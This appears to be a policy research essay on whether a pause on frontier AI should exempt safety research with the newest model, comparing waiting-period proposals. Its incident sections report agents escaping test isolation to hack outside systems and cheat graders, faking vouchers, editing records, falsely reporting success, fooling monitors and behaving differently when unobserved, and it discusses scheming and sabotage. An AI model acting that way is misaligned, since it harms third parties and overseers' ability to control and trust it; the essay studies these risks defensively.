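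Still, a score helps a model in ways that don't carry over to open-ended work. An agent with a score can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever works without needing to know why. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may make up for poor judgement about which ones are promising, but this requires a reliable way to reject the bad ones. In open-ended research a person has to reject them, and people can't read hundreds of reports a day. Someone also has to turn a vague worry into a measurable problem, and in the weak-to-strong trial people had done this before the agents started.

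Anthropic also notes that alignment research, unlike capabilities research, often involves these fuzzier problems. This weakens the case for an exemption, because if models are best at work with a clear score, and capabilities research has more of that work, then the newest model would add less to safety research than to the capabilities research that a pause forbids.

Wen and colleagues offer two reasons for hope. They found that checking the agents' methods was much quicker than devising them would have been, so people may be able to supervise more research than they can do themselves. And a good general solution to weak-to-strong supervision might let people train models on tasks that are hard to score. That solution is still a long way off, judging by the results of the one method they tried in production. Both reasons assume that the model isn't deliberately sabotaging the work.

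### What people can learn only from the newest model

Some findings concern one particular model, such as whether it can break into a network, whether its safeguards survive an attack, or whether it deceives its users. Researchers can't settle these questions by testing the previous model. A longer pause can make up for slower research, but it won't provide these answers if nobody is allowed to run the model in question.

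Outside testers get little time with a new model. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days before its release in September. It ran five kinds of task to judge whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI R&D at Anthropic, and called the result preliminary. It didn't try to assess the model's alignment. A pause could give testers months for both assessments if its rules let them use the model.

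Other findings require a model above a certain level of ability, though not necessarily the newest. In OpenAI's July 2026 breakout, for example, several copies of unreleased models worked together and took over one of the company's computing clusters, according to IFP. The cheating in Wen and colleagues' trial is a smaller example. To extract the correct labels, an agent had to estimate which five of its answers were least certain and design a series of submissions to test them.

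The usefulness of a training method can also change with the model. In the same trial, methods based on rewards or on examples in the prompt mostly failed because the models were small, and Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. Methods that work on weaker models can also fail on more capable ones. The method that failed on Sonnet 4 relied on the untrained model having a clear preference between two answers, and on Anthropic's production data that preference was too weak to be useful.

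But much of alignment research is about finding methods in the first place, and older models have been very useful for this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) used older Claude models to find out which kinds of training make a model behave well in situations it wasn't trained on. They trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour in a test built from fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the choice itself. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

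They also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its test score improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not, which is a valuable warning to anyone who judges a model by a single test. The study did not require access to the newest model, so a team could have done all of it under a pause with no exemption for new models.

The lesson may not hold for the next model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is describing one model in different situations, not different models. But if a method's effects often fail to carry over between situations in the same model, nobody should assume that they will carry over to a more capable one.

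*Teaching Claude Why* shows that some methods do carry over between situations. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which describes what usually happens. Together, the two findings suggest that researchers can use older models to search for methods, which takes many attempts, and then use the newest model to check the few that look best. Checking would involve further training of the newest model, or of a copy, followed by audits. An exemption clause that allowed only tests of the finished model would therefore block this check, where older models are least able to help.

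### How old the alternative would be

The value of an exemption also depends on how far the best older model is behind the newest one. The gap between a company's internal and public models gives some idea of this, because just before a release the staff have the new model and everyone else has only the old ones.

Release dates give one estimate of how far the newest model is ahead of the previous one. METR published its summary on Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. If Anthropic had stopped all use of Fable 5.2 that day, its staff could have gone back to Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, so Anthropic had a working version at least two weeks before release. It probably had one for longer, since developers normally test a model themselves before they show it to outsiders.

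Ability gives a longer answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, for November, report 174 for Fable 5.2, and the previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. According to the October issue, by Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, Opus 5.5 was level with GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had 166. Epoch's analysis in September found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing each gap by 14 and multiplying by 12 turns it into months of typical progress:

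| Older Anthropic model | Its score | Points behind Fable 5.2 | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | about 169 | 5 | 4.3 |
| Fable 5.1 | 166 | 8 | 6.9 |

Opus 5.5, the best alternative to Fable 5.2, was thus about seven weeks older but behind by about four months of progress in capability. The mismatch is partly because Fable 5.2 was above the earlier trend, and partly because Opus 5.5 belongs to a smaller and cheaper line of models, so the comparison mixes age with size. Fable 5.1 is a fairer comparison on size, but Anthropic's staff would not have had to fall back on it while Opus 5.5 was available.

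I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, for several reasons.

The scores also vary. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, two or three points below the figures above. A difference of that size corresponds to about two months, or half of the smaller estimate. I also inferred the score for Opus 5.5 from its tie with GPT-6 Astra in October.

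The rate of 14 points a year may be out of date. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarks show faster progress since its Mythos models, while Epoch's showed no acceleration as of August. At 20 points a year, the five-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 would equal three months of progress.

The index doesn't measure safety research either. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on it but scored 17 points lower on Epoch's own work. Models a few points apart on the index could differ greatly in research ability, or not at all.

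All these figures also describe released models. If Anthropic had a stronger unreleased model in November, the gap between what its staff and the public could use was bigger than the table suggests. The gap could grow further at the research-automation threshold, since a company whose models speed up its research might improve them several times between releases. IFP worries about this gap for a different reason, which is the power it would give the company.

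Normally, outside researchers get access to a company's newest model weeks or months after its staff do, when the company releases it. If a pause also stopped the release, researchers at universities and non-profits would remain several months behind the company's staff throughout the pause, or fall further behind if only the staff were exempt.

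## Deciding whether an untested model can be trusted with the work

The model that triggers a pause could add more to safety research than any earlier one, but people will know less about it. An exemption lets its developer run it during the pause. The model might do harm while people test or use it, or produce safety research that looks sound but isn't. People could then rely on that research when they decide whether to end the pause.

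### The 2026 testing incidents

In the test that led to OpenAI's July 2026 breakout, agents (copies of a model that work through a task on their own) had to solve hacking problems without internet access or contact with one another. Many got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

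The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader would check how they had found it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. In July, Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. It found a fourth in August. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet, although Claude had been told in its instructions that they weren't. The incident that most worries Anthropic is one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed.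 Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. An unreleased research model also broke into outside systems, but stopped when it worked out that they were real.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave its agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but in several cases only a person's alertness prevented it. Meta has reported similar behaviour in its own tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*.

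### What the companies concluded

OpenAI and Anthropic both partly blame training. OpenAI found that a training run behind its research model had reinforced complex forms of cheating. Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that none of the public models tested in the same simulations behaved as badly.

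Both companies also found fault with how people had run the tests. OpenAI hadn't applied the protections it uses for customers or switched on its monitors, which are AI systems that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. It thinks its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. People had missed earlier signs too. A team at OpenAI saw agents reaching the internet in late May, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

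In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It corrected this explanation after re-running Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but continued much as before, and only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Anthropic now describes two faults: biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness. Its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

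Testing can be hazardous even though nobody has to rely on what the model produces, and all of these incidents happened in testing. Developers switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, and Anthropic notes that cyber evaluations reward persistence and ingenuity and run many thousands of times. A pause that exempted only testing would therefore still allow work in the most hazardous setting of 2026.

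The danger varies a great deal with the conditions. Anthropic found about one incident for every 47,000 runs it searched, while AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. The gap is large, but the rates aren't comparable, since AISI left the internet open and one model caused most of the unsanctioned actions. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But isolation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents got onto the internet through flaws that nobody knew about in an environment designed to keep them off it.

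### Research that is wrong without anyone noticing

A model can also do damage without leaving its test environment if it gets the research wrong. Sometimes the cause is carelessness. When METR's investigators used AI agents to analyse the records of the OpenAI incident, one agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.

More review may not solve this. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that because developers train models partly on people's approval, the mistakes that survive tend to be ones people don't catch. An AI's mistakes may also differ from a person's. In one of their examples, an agent writes a test for hidden goals and gives the file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. A reviewer who checked only the experiment's logic would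 miss this.

Models already often game the score. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts, according to company figures collected by Bowkis and colleagues. Models cheat most when a task has no solution, and many problems in safety research may have none.

The worst case is a model that gets the research wrong on purpose. Researchers call a model "scheming" if it covertly and strategically pursues a goal of its own. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a primer on internal use from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that a company could unknowingly use such a model for AI R&D or in place of its safety researchers. The model could sabotage the work or quietly do it worse than it could.

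The incidents of 2026 are much better evidence of gaming than of scheming. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research described the OpenAI agents as seeking a high score, not pursuing a long-term plan. In its own four incidents, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. But in AISI's most serious case, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after somebody challenged it. A model can deceive people in pursuit of a score, and its research would be just as hard to check whatever its motive.

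Correct results can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a model writes ten papers on whether another model is scheming, and each paper's results are twice as likely if that model is safe as if it is scheming. If the odds start even and the papers are independent, together they reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption about how models work, and there remains a 10% chance that the assumption is false and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for AI research than for human research, because copies of one model share the same training and therefore many of the same blind spots.

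In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Alignment researchers can't count on this, because the experiment that exposes a mistake may be the release of a dangerous model. A pause helps by giving people longer to find errors before anyone builds on them, though the errors they still haven't found when it ends will matter most.

### The circularity problem

To rely on a model's alignment research, people need to know that the model isn't misleading them, which itself takes good alignment research. If the same model supplies that research, they are using its own work to judge whether it is reliable. Bowkis and colleagues describe a longer version of this problem, in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is safe, so an early mistake carries over to later generations. A pause stops this sequence at one model, but that model's research could still persuade people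 to resume development.

One reply is that people can check research they couldn't have produced. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks this holds for empirical work, where people can repeat an experiment to see whether they get the same result. He is much less hopeful about what he calls conceptual research, such as identifying new threats or judging an overall safety strategy. People can check that work only by thinking and arguing, as they do in philosophy and politics, where they seldom settle disagreements.

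Checking also gets harder if the model may be hiding something. Carlsmith compares it to reviewing an employee's code. A review that catches honest mistakes may miss a bug the employee hid on purpose, so the manager also needs some reason to trust the employee. Nobody has such a reason yet with an untested model. The developer can at least check whether training rewarded the model for cheating, which Anthropic's experiment suggests is a bad sign.

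Another reply is to have older models, with longer records, review the new one's work. OpenAI found that its monitors were very good at flagging the July activity after the event, although it had improved them with hindsight. But when Anthropic ran some of its newer monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, they accepted the model's reasoning that its environment was simulated and did not flag its behaviour. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the OpenAI incident, even though copies of Sol had taken part in it. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied.

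Being older does not by itself make a model trustworthy. Opus 4.7 was already public when Anthropic found that it had attacked a real company. Older models from the same developer may also share the new model's blind spots. Another developer's models would share fewer of them, but the company could use those models as reviewers only if it were willing to show them its research.

The most convincing reply is that people can test some results for themselves. In one Anthropic experiment, AI agents looked for training methods that would correct faults such as deception. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and held up in a separate audit of the model's behaviour. People could test the method by training a model with it and measuring the result, without having to believe the agents' account of why it worked.

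But the measurements are proxies, since nobody can safely give a model real power to see how it behaves. The audits that gave Anthropic no warning about Mythos 5 were also direct tests. A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about the incident, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see its answers.

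Carlsmith would escape the circle by starting with empirical work that people can check, and using it to improve their methods for checking everything else. For example, researchers could take scientific results that a model hasn't seen and test whether people who don't know the field can use the model to reach the right answer. This is the best of the replies, because it doesn't require anyone to trust the model at the outset. It could still fail if the model sabotages the early work, or if that work never produces methods good enough to check conceptual research.

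### How much assurance to demand

A drafter could avoid these uncertainties by demanding near-proof that the model is safe before it does any research. Companies call this a safety case, a structured argument that others can audit. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood Research member of METR's team, doubts that companies could produce one with high assurance for AI that outperforms the best human experts, if they build such AI within about four years. He defines high assurance as a total existential risk from the company of less than about 0.25%.

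Even if all the evidence turned out well, which he thinks is about 15% likely, he might still put the chance that the model is scheming at 3%. The company would then need to cut the remaining risk by a factor of about 12 through other means, chiefly controls that prevent harm even from a scheming model. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that controls can't reduce the risk even tenfold without unacceptable drawbacks. He also doubts that the company could stop the most capable states from stealing such a model.

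Greenblatt also considers whether earlier AI systems could do enough safety work in time. Under optimistic assumptions, they might add six years' worth of research, but five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold. Before relying on those systems, the company would need a safety case that they weren't sabotaging the work, which is the circularity problem again.

His argument concerns companies in a race and leaves out a pause that binds everyone. Such a pause would give testers more time, but it wouldn't make scheming easier to rule out. If he is roughly right, a rule that required high assurance before any research use would exempt almost no research. The realistic alternative is to limit the damage a wrong result could do, and to require more evidence as the potential damage grows.

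In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt treats trust as a matter of degree: people can rely on a model for some tasks and keep it under close control for others. He would also choose models that are only slightly more capable than the job requires, because more capable ones are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. A developer should therefore have to explain why an older model wouldn't be enough, and the drafter could make this a condition of research use.

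### Different conditions for testing and research

While people study the new model, someone has to isolate it, watch it work and have the authority to stop it. How much containment the model needs depends on the study. Interpretability research that examines the model's internals while it answers questions, without giving it any tools, is far less risky than asking it to attack software.

When the model works as a researcher, people need to contain it and find errors in its results. Containment may be easier in one respect, because the safeguards can stay on. In an evaluation that OpenAI built after its incident, a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses. But a research agent also needs code, data and compute, so it may be able to do damage without breaking out of containment. A flawed result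 also continues to do damage after the agent has stopped.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test for scheming before any internal use, give staff different levels of access according to need, and set up two bodies to oversee internal use. Under these recommendations, a model would have to be tested before it could be used for research. A clause that exempted all "safety research" would let a developer start using a model for research on the same day it started testing it.

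### From testing to research

The table gives an order in which a developer could extend the model's work during a pause.

| Step | What the new model does | What stops the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Contained testing | Undergoes evaluation, red-teaming and interpretability work in isolation | It reaches an outside system, contacts other copies without permission or tampers with records, or a monitor misses something that people find later |
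| Narrow research | Works on short tasks with results that people can reproduce, using small or older models | It hides cheating, its results fail when people repeat them, or reviewers miss too many deliberate errors |
| Wider research | Plans and runs longer projects, including some that people can't fully check | Independent experts can't agree whether its main results are right, or the evidence turns out to rest on one untested assumption |

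Anthropic advises outside testers to have the model try to escape from the test environment before a test starts, under close supervision, with no internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. Testers should also confirm that every task has a solution, because agents look for other routes when a task has none. Limits should be phrased as instructions, because "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone leaves a connection open, when "you do not have internet access" would be false.

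A warning is useful only if somebody has to act on it. When an alert is among the most severe, OpenAI now expects staff to halt the activity behind it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anthropic's system blocks a suspicious action before alerting a person, which is better when an agent can do harm in minutes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

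A warning sign in testing should delay the model's use in research but not stop the testing, because people would have even more reason to study the model. OpenAI has followed a similar order in restarting its work after the incident. It is doing small training runs and evaluations first, while its largest training run is on hold.

The lack of a warning is weaker evidence than a warning, as Anthropic found with Mythos 5. The first research tasks should therefore be ones where a wrong answer would do little harm, such as reducing a known fault in a small model that nobody will release. The people who repeat the experiment should choose test cases without the new model's help and use only ones it has never seen.

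Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise that could help people decide when to move on to wider research. One team has an AI hide errors in a set of research papers, and another team tries to find them with AI assistance. If the reviewers miss many of the errors, they aren't ready for harder work, even if the model's own results have been good. The new model should hide some of the errors, because an older model's errors may be easier to spot.

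In wider research, people must start to rely on work they can only partly check. They can limit the risk by extending the model's role one kind of task at a time and by asking for evidence from methods that don't share the same assumptions. People should still be the ones to judge whether the pause can safely end. The model may supply experiments to inform that judgement, but the case for ending the pause should still hold if reviewers discard every result they couldn't test or follow themselves.

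## Writing the rule: which uses are allowed, to whom and when

A developer that wants to move a new model from contained testing to research needs a rule its staff can apply on any given day. Companies and outside writers proposed or tried several such rules in the second half of 2026. These rules differ in what triggers them, what they forbid and exempt, who decides, and when they end.

A borderline request makes the differences easier to see. Suppose that a developer finished training a frontier model five days ago, and its evaluations team now wants the model to write harder hacking tests for its successor, because it passes most of the existing ones. The new model would be doing safety research. But a hacking test consists of a task and a program that grades each attempt, and a developer can use both to train a model to hack better.

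### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He fears that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He proposes a law for frontier companies instead.

One of the law's five parts is a waiting period, "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could extend substantially. During this period, a company could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. Häggström (2026) reproduces the passage in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

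For years, companies have used AI models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code that filters training data. Amodei considers this unremarkable, but he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow full recursive self-improvement. He wants a principled line between the two.

A waiting period bars the newest model from all capabilities research, however mundane, so nobody has to decide which of the tasks in between are too automated. Amodei compares this to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) quote the comparison and point out that research would continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

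The phrase "significantly greater" leaves a loophole. A company could improve its model in ten small steps, argue that no single step was significant, and use each version to build the next. Eli Lifland of AI Futures modelled the proposal as covering every incremental improvement, an assumption he calls generous (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

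The proposed law would also require a company to assess the risks, including misalignment, each time it began to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government could block internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. So a model that had done badly in testing would not automatically be cleared for use when the waiting period ended.

The evaluations team could probably go ahead under this law, because a test that only measures the successor does not enhance it. But if engineers later trained the successor on the tests, the company would have used the new model to enhance a future one. The team's request, lawful when it was made, could then become a violation because of a decision the team had no part in.

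### Anthropic's 14-day version

Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Parekh (2026) writes in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that safety and security work can still use the model. That exemption goes well beyond testing. On the first day, before testers have learned much about the model, it could plan alignment experiments or search the company's systems for security flaws.

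Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's case for a 14-day wait. Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from starting work on its successor immediately and gives people more time to study it first. Reece, a software developer, agrees that this could limit the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He also objects that Amodei recommends at least 60 days but will not adopt them unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should take any delay it can get, whatever its rivals do.

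Anthropic's commitment depends on the aim of the research. The evaluations team aims to measure the successor, so it could start using the new model on the first day. But if a capabilities team takes the finished tests on the tenth day and trains another model on them, it is hard to say that anyone has applied the new model to forbidden research, because it helped with the tests for a permitted purpose. A drafter could close this gap by barring anyone from training a more capable model on the output of exempt work until the waiting period ends. This would be a very small burden in a 14-day wait but a large one in a pause lasting years, because almost everything the new model wrote would be under the same restriction.

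When the 14 days start also matters, because staff may use a model widely before it is finished, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos. If the 14 days start only when training ends, a company could do a month of capabilities research with a nearly finished version, wait 14 days, and still technically comply with the rule.

Anthropic decides for itself which projects qualify and whether to keep the rule. Amodei has said that the company may increase the number of days, as The Straits Times reports, but he describes its voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. In February 2026, the company rolled back a larger commitment to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

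The trial is still useful to anyone drafting a law. Lifland values it partly as practice. Anthropic's staff will presumably get many requests like the one for hacking tests, and a record of how they decided each one would help a regulator more than another abstract definition of safety research.

### What continued during the pre-training delay

Anthropic also postponed pre-training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if its progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January.

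This measure postpones one large pre-training run and leaves the company free to use the models it already has. As Lifland notes, research and development continued, so staff could keep looking for better training methods and apply them all when pre-training began. That is a serious omission for a pause on capabilities. Lifland expects the delay to slow dangerous capabilities less than the 14-day wait would, if Anthropic kept to that wait throughout the automation of AI research.

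The delay changed what people worked on. Parekh reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from its main capabilities teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that over 100 more were due to follow, including several of the most senior capabilities leads. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models to find a large share of them.

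Searching for security flaws is a good candidate for early exempt work because people can usually confirm a flaw by reproducing it, without having to trust the model's judgement. But they do have to give the model access to the systems it searches, and with an untested model that access may be the bigger risk.

### OpenAI's slowdown

OpenAI slowed down in August 2026 for two reasons. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. "Critical" is a threshold in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cites internal evaluations and expert assessments as the basis for the announcement. Astra had not taken part in the July attack. The slowdown was voluntary,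 although OpenAI told the White House it would delay the model's release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what stopped:

- Immediately after the incident, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet.
- It halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of post-training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.
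- It put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold without setting a date for its return.
- Many projects involving Astra stayed on hold until staff could move them to more secure computing environments.

Smaller training runs and evaluations continued so that researchers could see how the models behaved, check the safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment before the largest run. Product work and most other research also continued, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*.

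OpenAI reviewed the halted projects one at a time. Some resumed quickly under new controls, while others needed changes first. Programs written by a model must now run in stronger isolation, designed to keep one compromised program from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks. AI monitors must cover all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and every use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models.

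These conditions depend on what a model can access and hardly at all on the work's purpose. A safety experiment that needs code execution has to wait for a secure environment, while a capabilities experiment that already has one can go ahead. Purpose affects only the order in which projects move to the new environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment projects first. Basing the rule on access makes sense after an accident during testing, because a general exemption for evaluations would have let the most dangerous activity continue. It makes less sense as a limit on capabilities, because capabilities research resumes in full once engineers have moved it.

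The evaluations team would therefore be near the front of the queue, and could have the new model write and run its hacking tests as soon as the team had an isolated, monitored place for this work. Anyone could then train the successor on those tests under the same security conditions.

OpenAI's own staff decide when the evidence is good enough to continue. In September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed formalizing this step by requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, with full safety cases as a long-term aim. Unlike a fixed waiting period, such a requirement stays in force until developers produce the evidence.

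### A wait with testing only

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes the narrowest of the proposed rules for internal use: "No checkpoint may be used internally for purposes beyond safety testing" until a set number of days after the developer registers it. A checkpoint is a version of a model that the developer can save at any point during training.

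The developer registers a checkpoint by filing its hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the model's exact numerical contents, so the auditor can later confirm which version the developer registered without holding a copy of the model. A legislature would initially set the wait at ten days and might raise it to 90. Wang expects the necessary time to grow, because more capable models may have faults that appear only during long tasks, when agents work in groups, or when a model remembers earlier work.

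Two details fix weaknesses in the other waiting periods. A family of models comes under the rule once any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, so a company could not avoid the rule by making a series of small improvements. The wait also applies to unfinished versions, so staff could not use a nearly complete model for research in the weeks before its training ended. A company that wrongly claimed a model was exempt would face a penalty, and a minimum capability level would keep harmless models outside the rule.

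Wang also provides for emergencies. If a harmful model was already causing damage and the developer had just trained one that could counter it, the auditor could release that checkpoint early, for that incident only. The legislature or a standards body would then confirm or revoke the decision. This is a sensible addition to almost any rule, because a company in an emergency would otherwise have to choose between breaking the law and withholding help.

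However, the rule lets a developer keep training the checkpoint during the wait. Wang thinks a ban on further training would encourage developers to take fewer checkpoints for testing, and that they would accumulate better methods in the meantime and apply them all at once. These are good reasons to allow training in a system meant to make testing routine, but they aren't enough in a pause, because the pause exists to stop further training. A drafter could borrow Wang's testing-only clause but would have to leave out the permission to keep training.

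Whether the rule allows the request for hacking tests depends on the meaning of "safety testing". Wang introduces the rule as a requirement to test a new model before its developer uses it internally, so the natural reading is that people may test the checkpoint but may not use it to write tests for another model. The phrase might seem to cover that use too, and adding "of that checkpoint" after "safety testing" would settle the meaning. Under the natural reading, with a ten-day wait, the evaluations team would have to come back five days later. In the meantime, the developer could be training the successor from the same checkpoint.

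### A minimum age for models used in research

AI Futures would let companies use a model for AI R&D only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule depends on the model's age, so nobody has to measure how capable it is or decide whether it is a significant advance. The rule covers research that the model has "conducted or assisted", so an engineer who asked a new model to correct one line of training code would break it.

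The group also considers a limit based on ability, such as a maximum score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) calls the age limit a "lag" and the ability limit a "freeze". A lag eventually makes every model available for research, however capable it is, while a freeze keeps any model above the limit unavailable until somebody raises it. A freeze is closer to what a pause needs, but it brings back the problem of measuring ability, and a company could gain by having its model do badly on the test.

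AI Futures likes the nine-month rule for several reasons:

- It delays the point at which AI systems could sabotage research, or train the next model to share their own goals.
- Companies would probably release models to the public before using them for AI R&D, which would give society time to respond.
- It has the largest effect when progress is fast. If models improve little in nine months, a company loses little by using an older one, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to object.

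The group treats its exemption for safety research as optional, so the evaluations team's choices depend on whether the exemption is included. If it is, the team could use the new model to write the hacking tests immediately. Otherwise, the team would have to use a model at least nine months old, which might not be able to write tasks that are hard for the new model. If the team waited until the new model was nine months old, its successor might already exist.

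The third answer comes from the group's fallback, under which companies must publish their safety research. The new model could then write the tests, but publishing them would make many of them unreliable. Other developers could train on them, and they might end up in the successor's training data, allowing it to score well without being able to do anything similar in practice. AI Futures would let researchers ask an auditor for permission to withhold particular material, and tests are an obvious candidate.

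### Public release before internal research

Jacob Brinton and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would tie internal research to public release. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton proposes that AI companies be allowed to use only publicly released models for internal R&D. He wants outsiders to be able to see what is happening and thinks the gap between internal and public models intensifies the race. From a chart in METR's report on Anthropic, he calculates that the company's internal models led its public ones by an average of about five points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. He doesn't think the rule would slow progress enough on its own.

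In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) starts from Amodei's waiting period and adds the condition that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use the model for at least 90 days. Companies would not have to release every model they trained, and could take time before a release to make the model honest and build safeguards against misuse.

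*Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) presents an argument that a company that doesn't trust a model with the public shouldn't let it build the next one. The reasons given are that building the next model is the most dangerous thing anyone can do with the current one, and that the problems a company must solve before a safe public release are a subset of those it must solve before trusting the model with its successor. The post summarises this as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one.

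The second step is the doubtful one. Millions of strangers can use a public model, and some of them want help with a biological weapon, whereas the users of an internal model are mostly staff the company has vetted. A company could have good evidence that its model doesn't sabotage research and still be unable to stop a determined stranger from misusing it. Patel replies that monitors too weak to catch a user making a weapon won't catch agents corrupting the next model's training data. That is persuasive if the company uses the same monitors for both jobs, but much less so if it has built separate ones.

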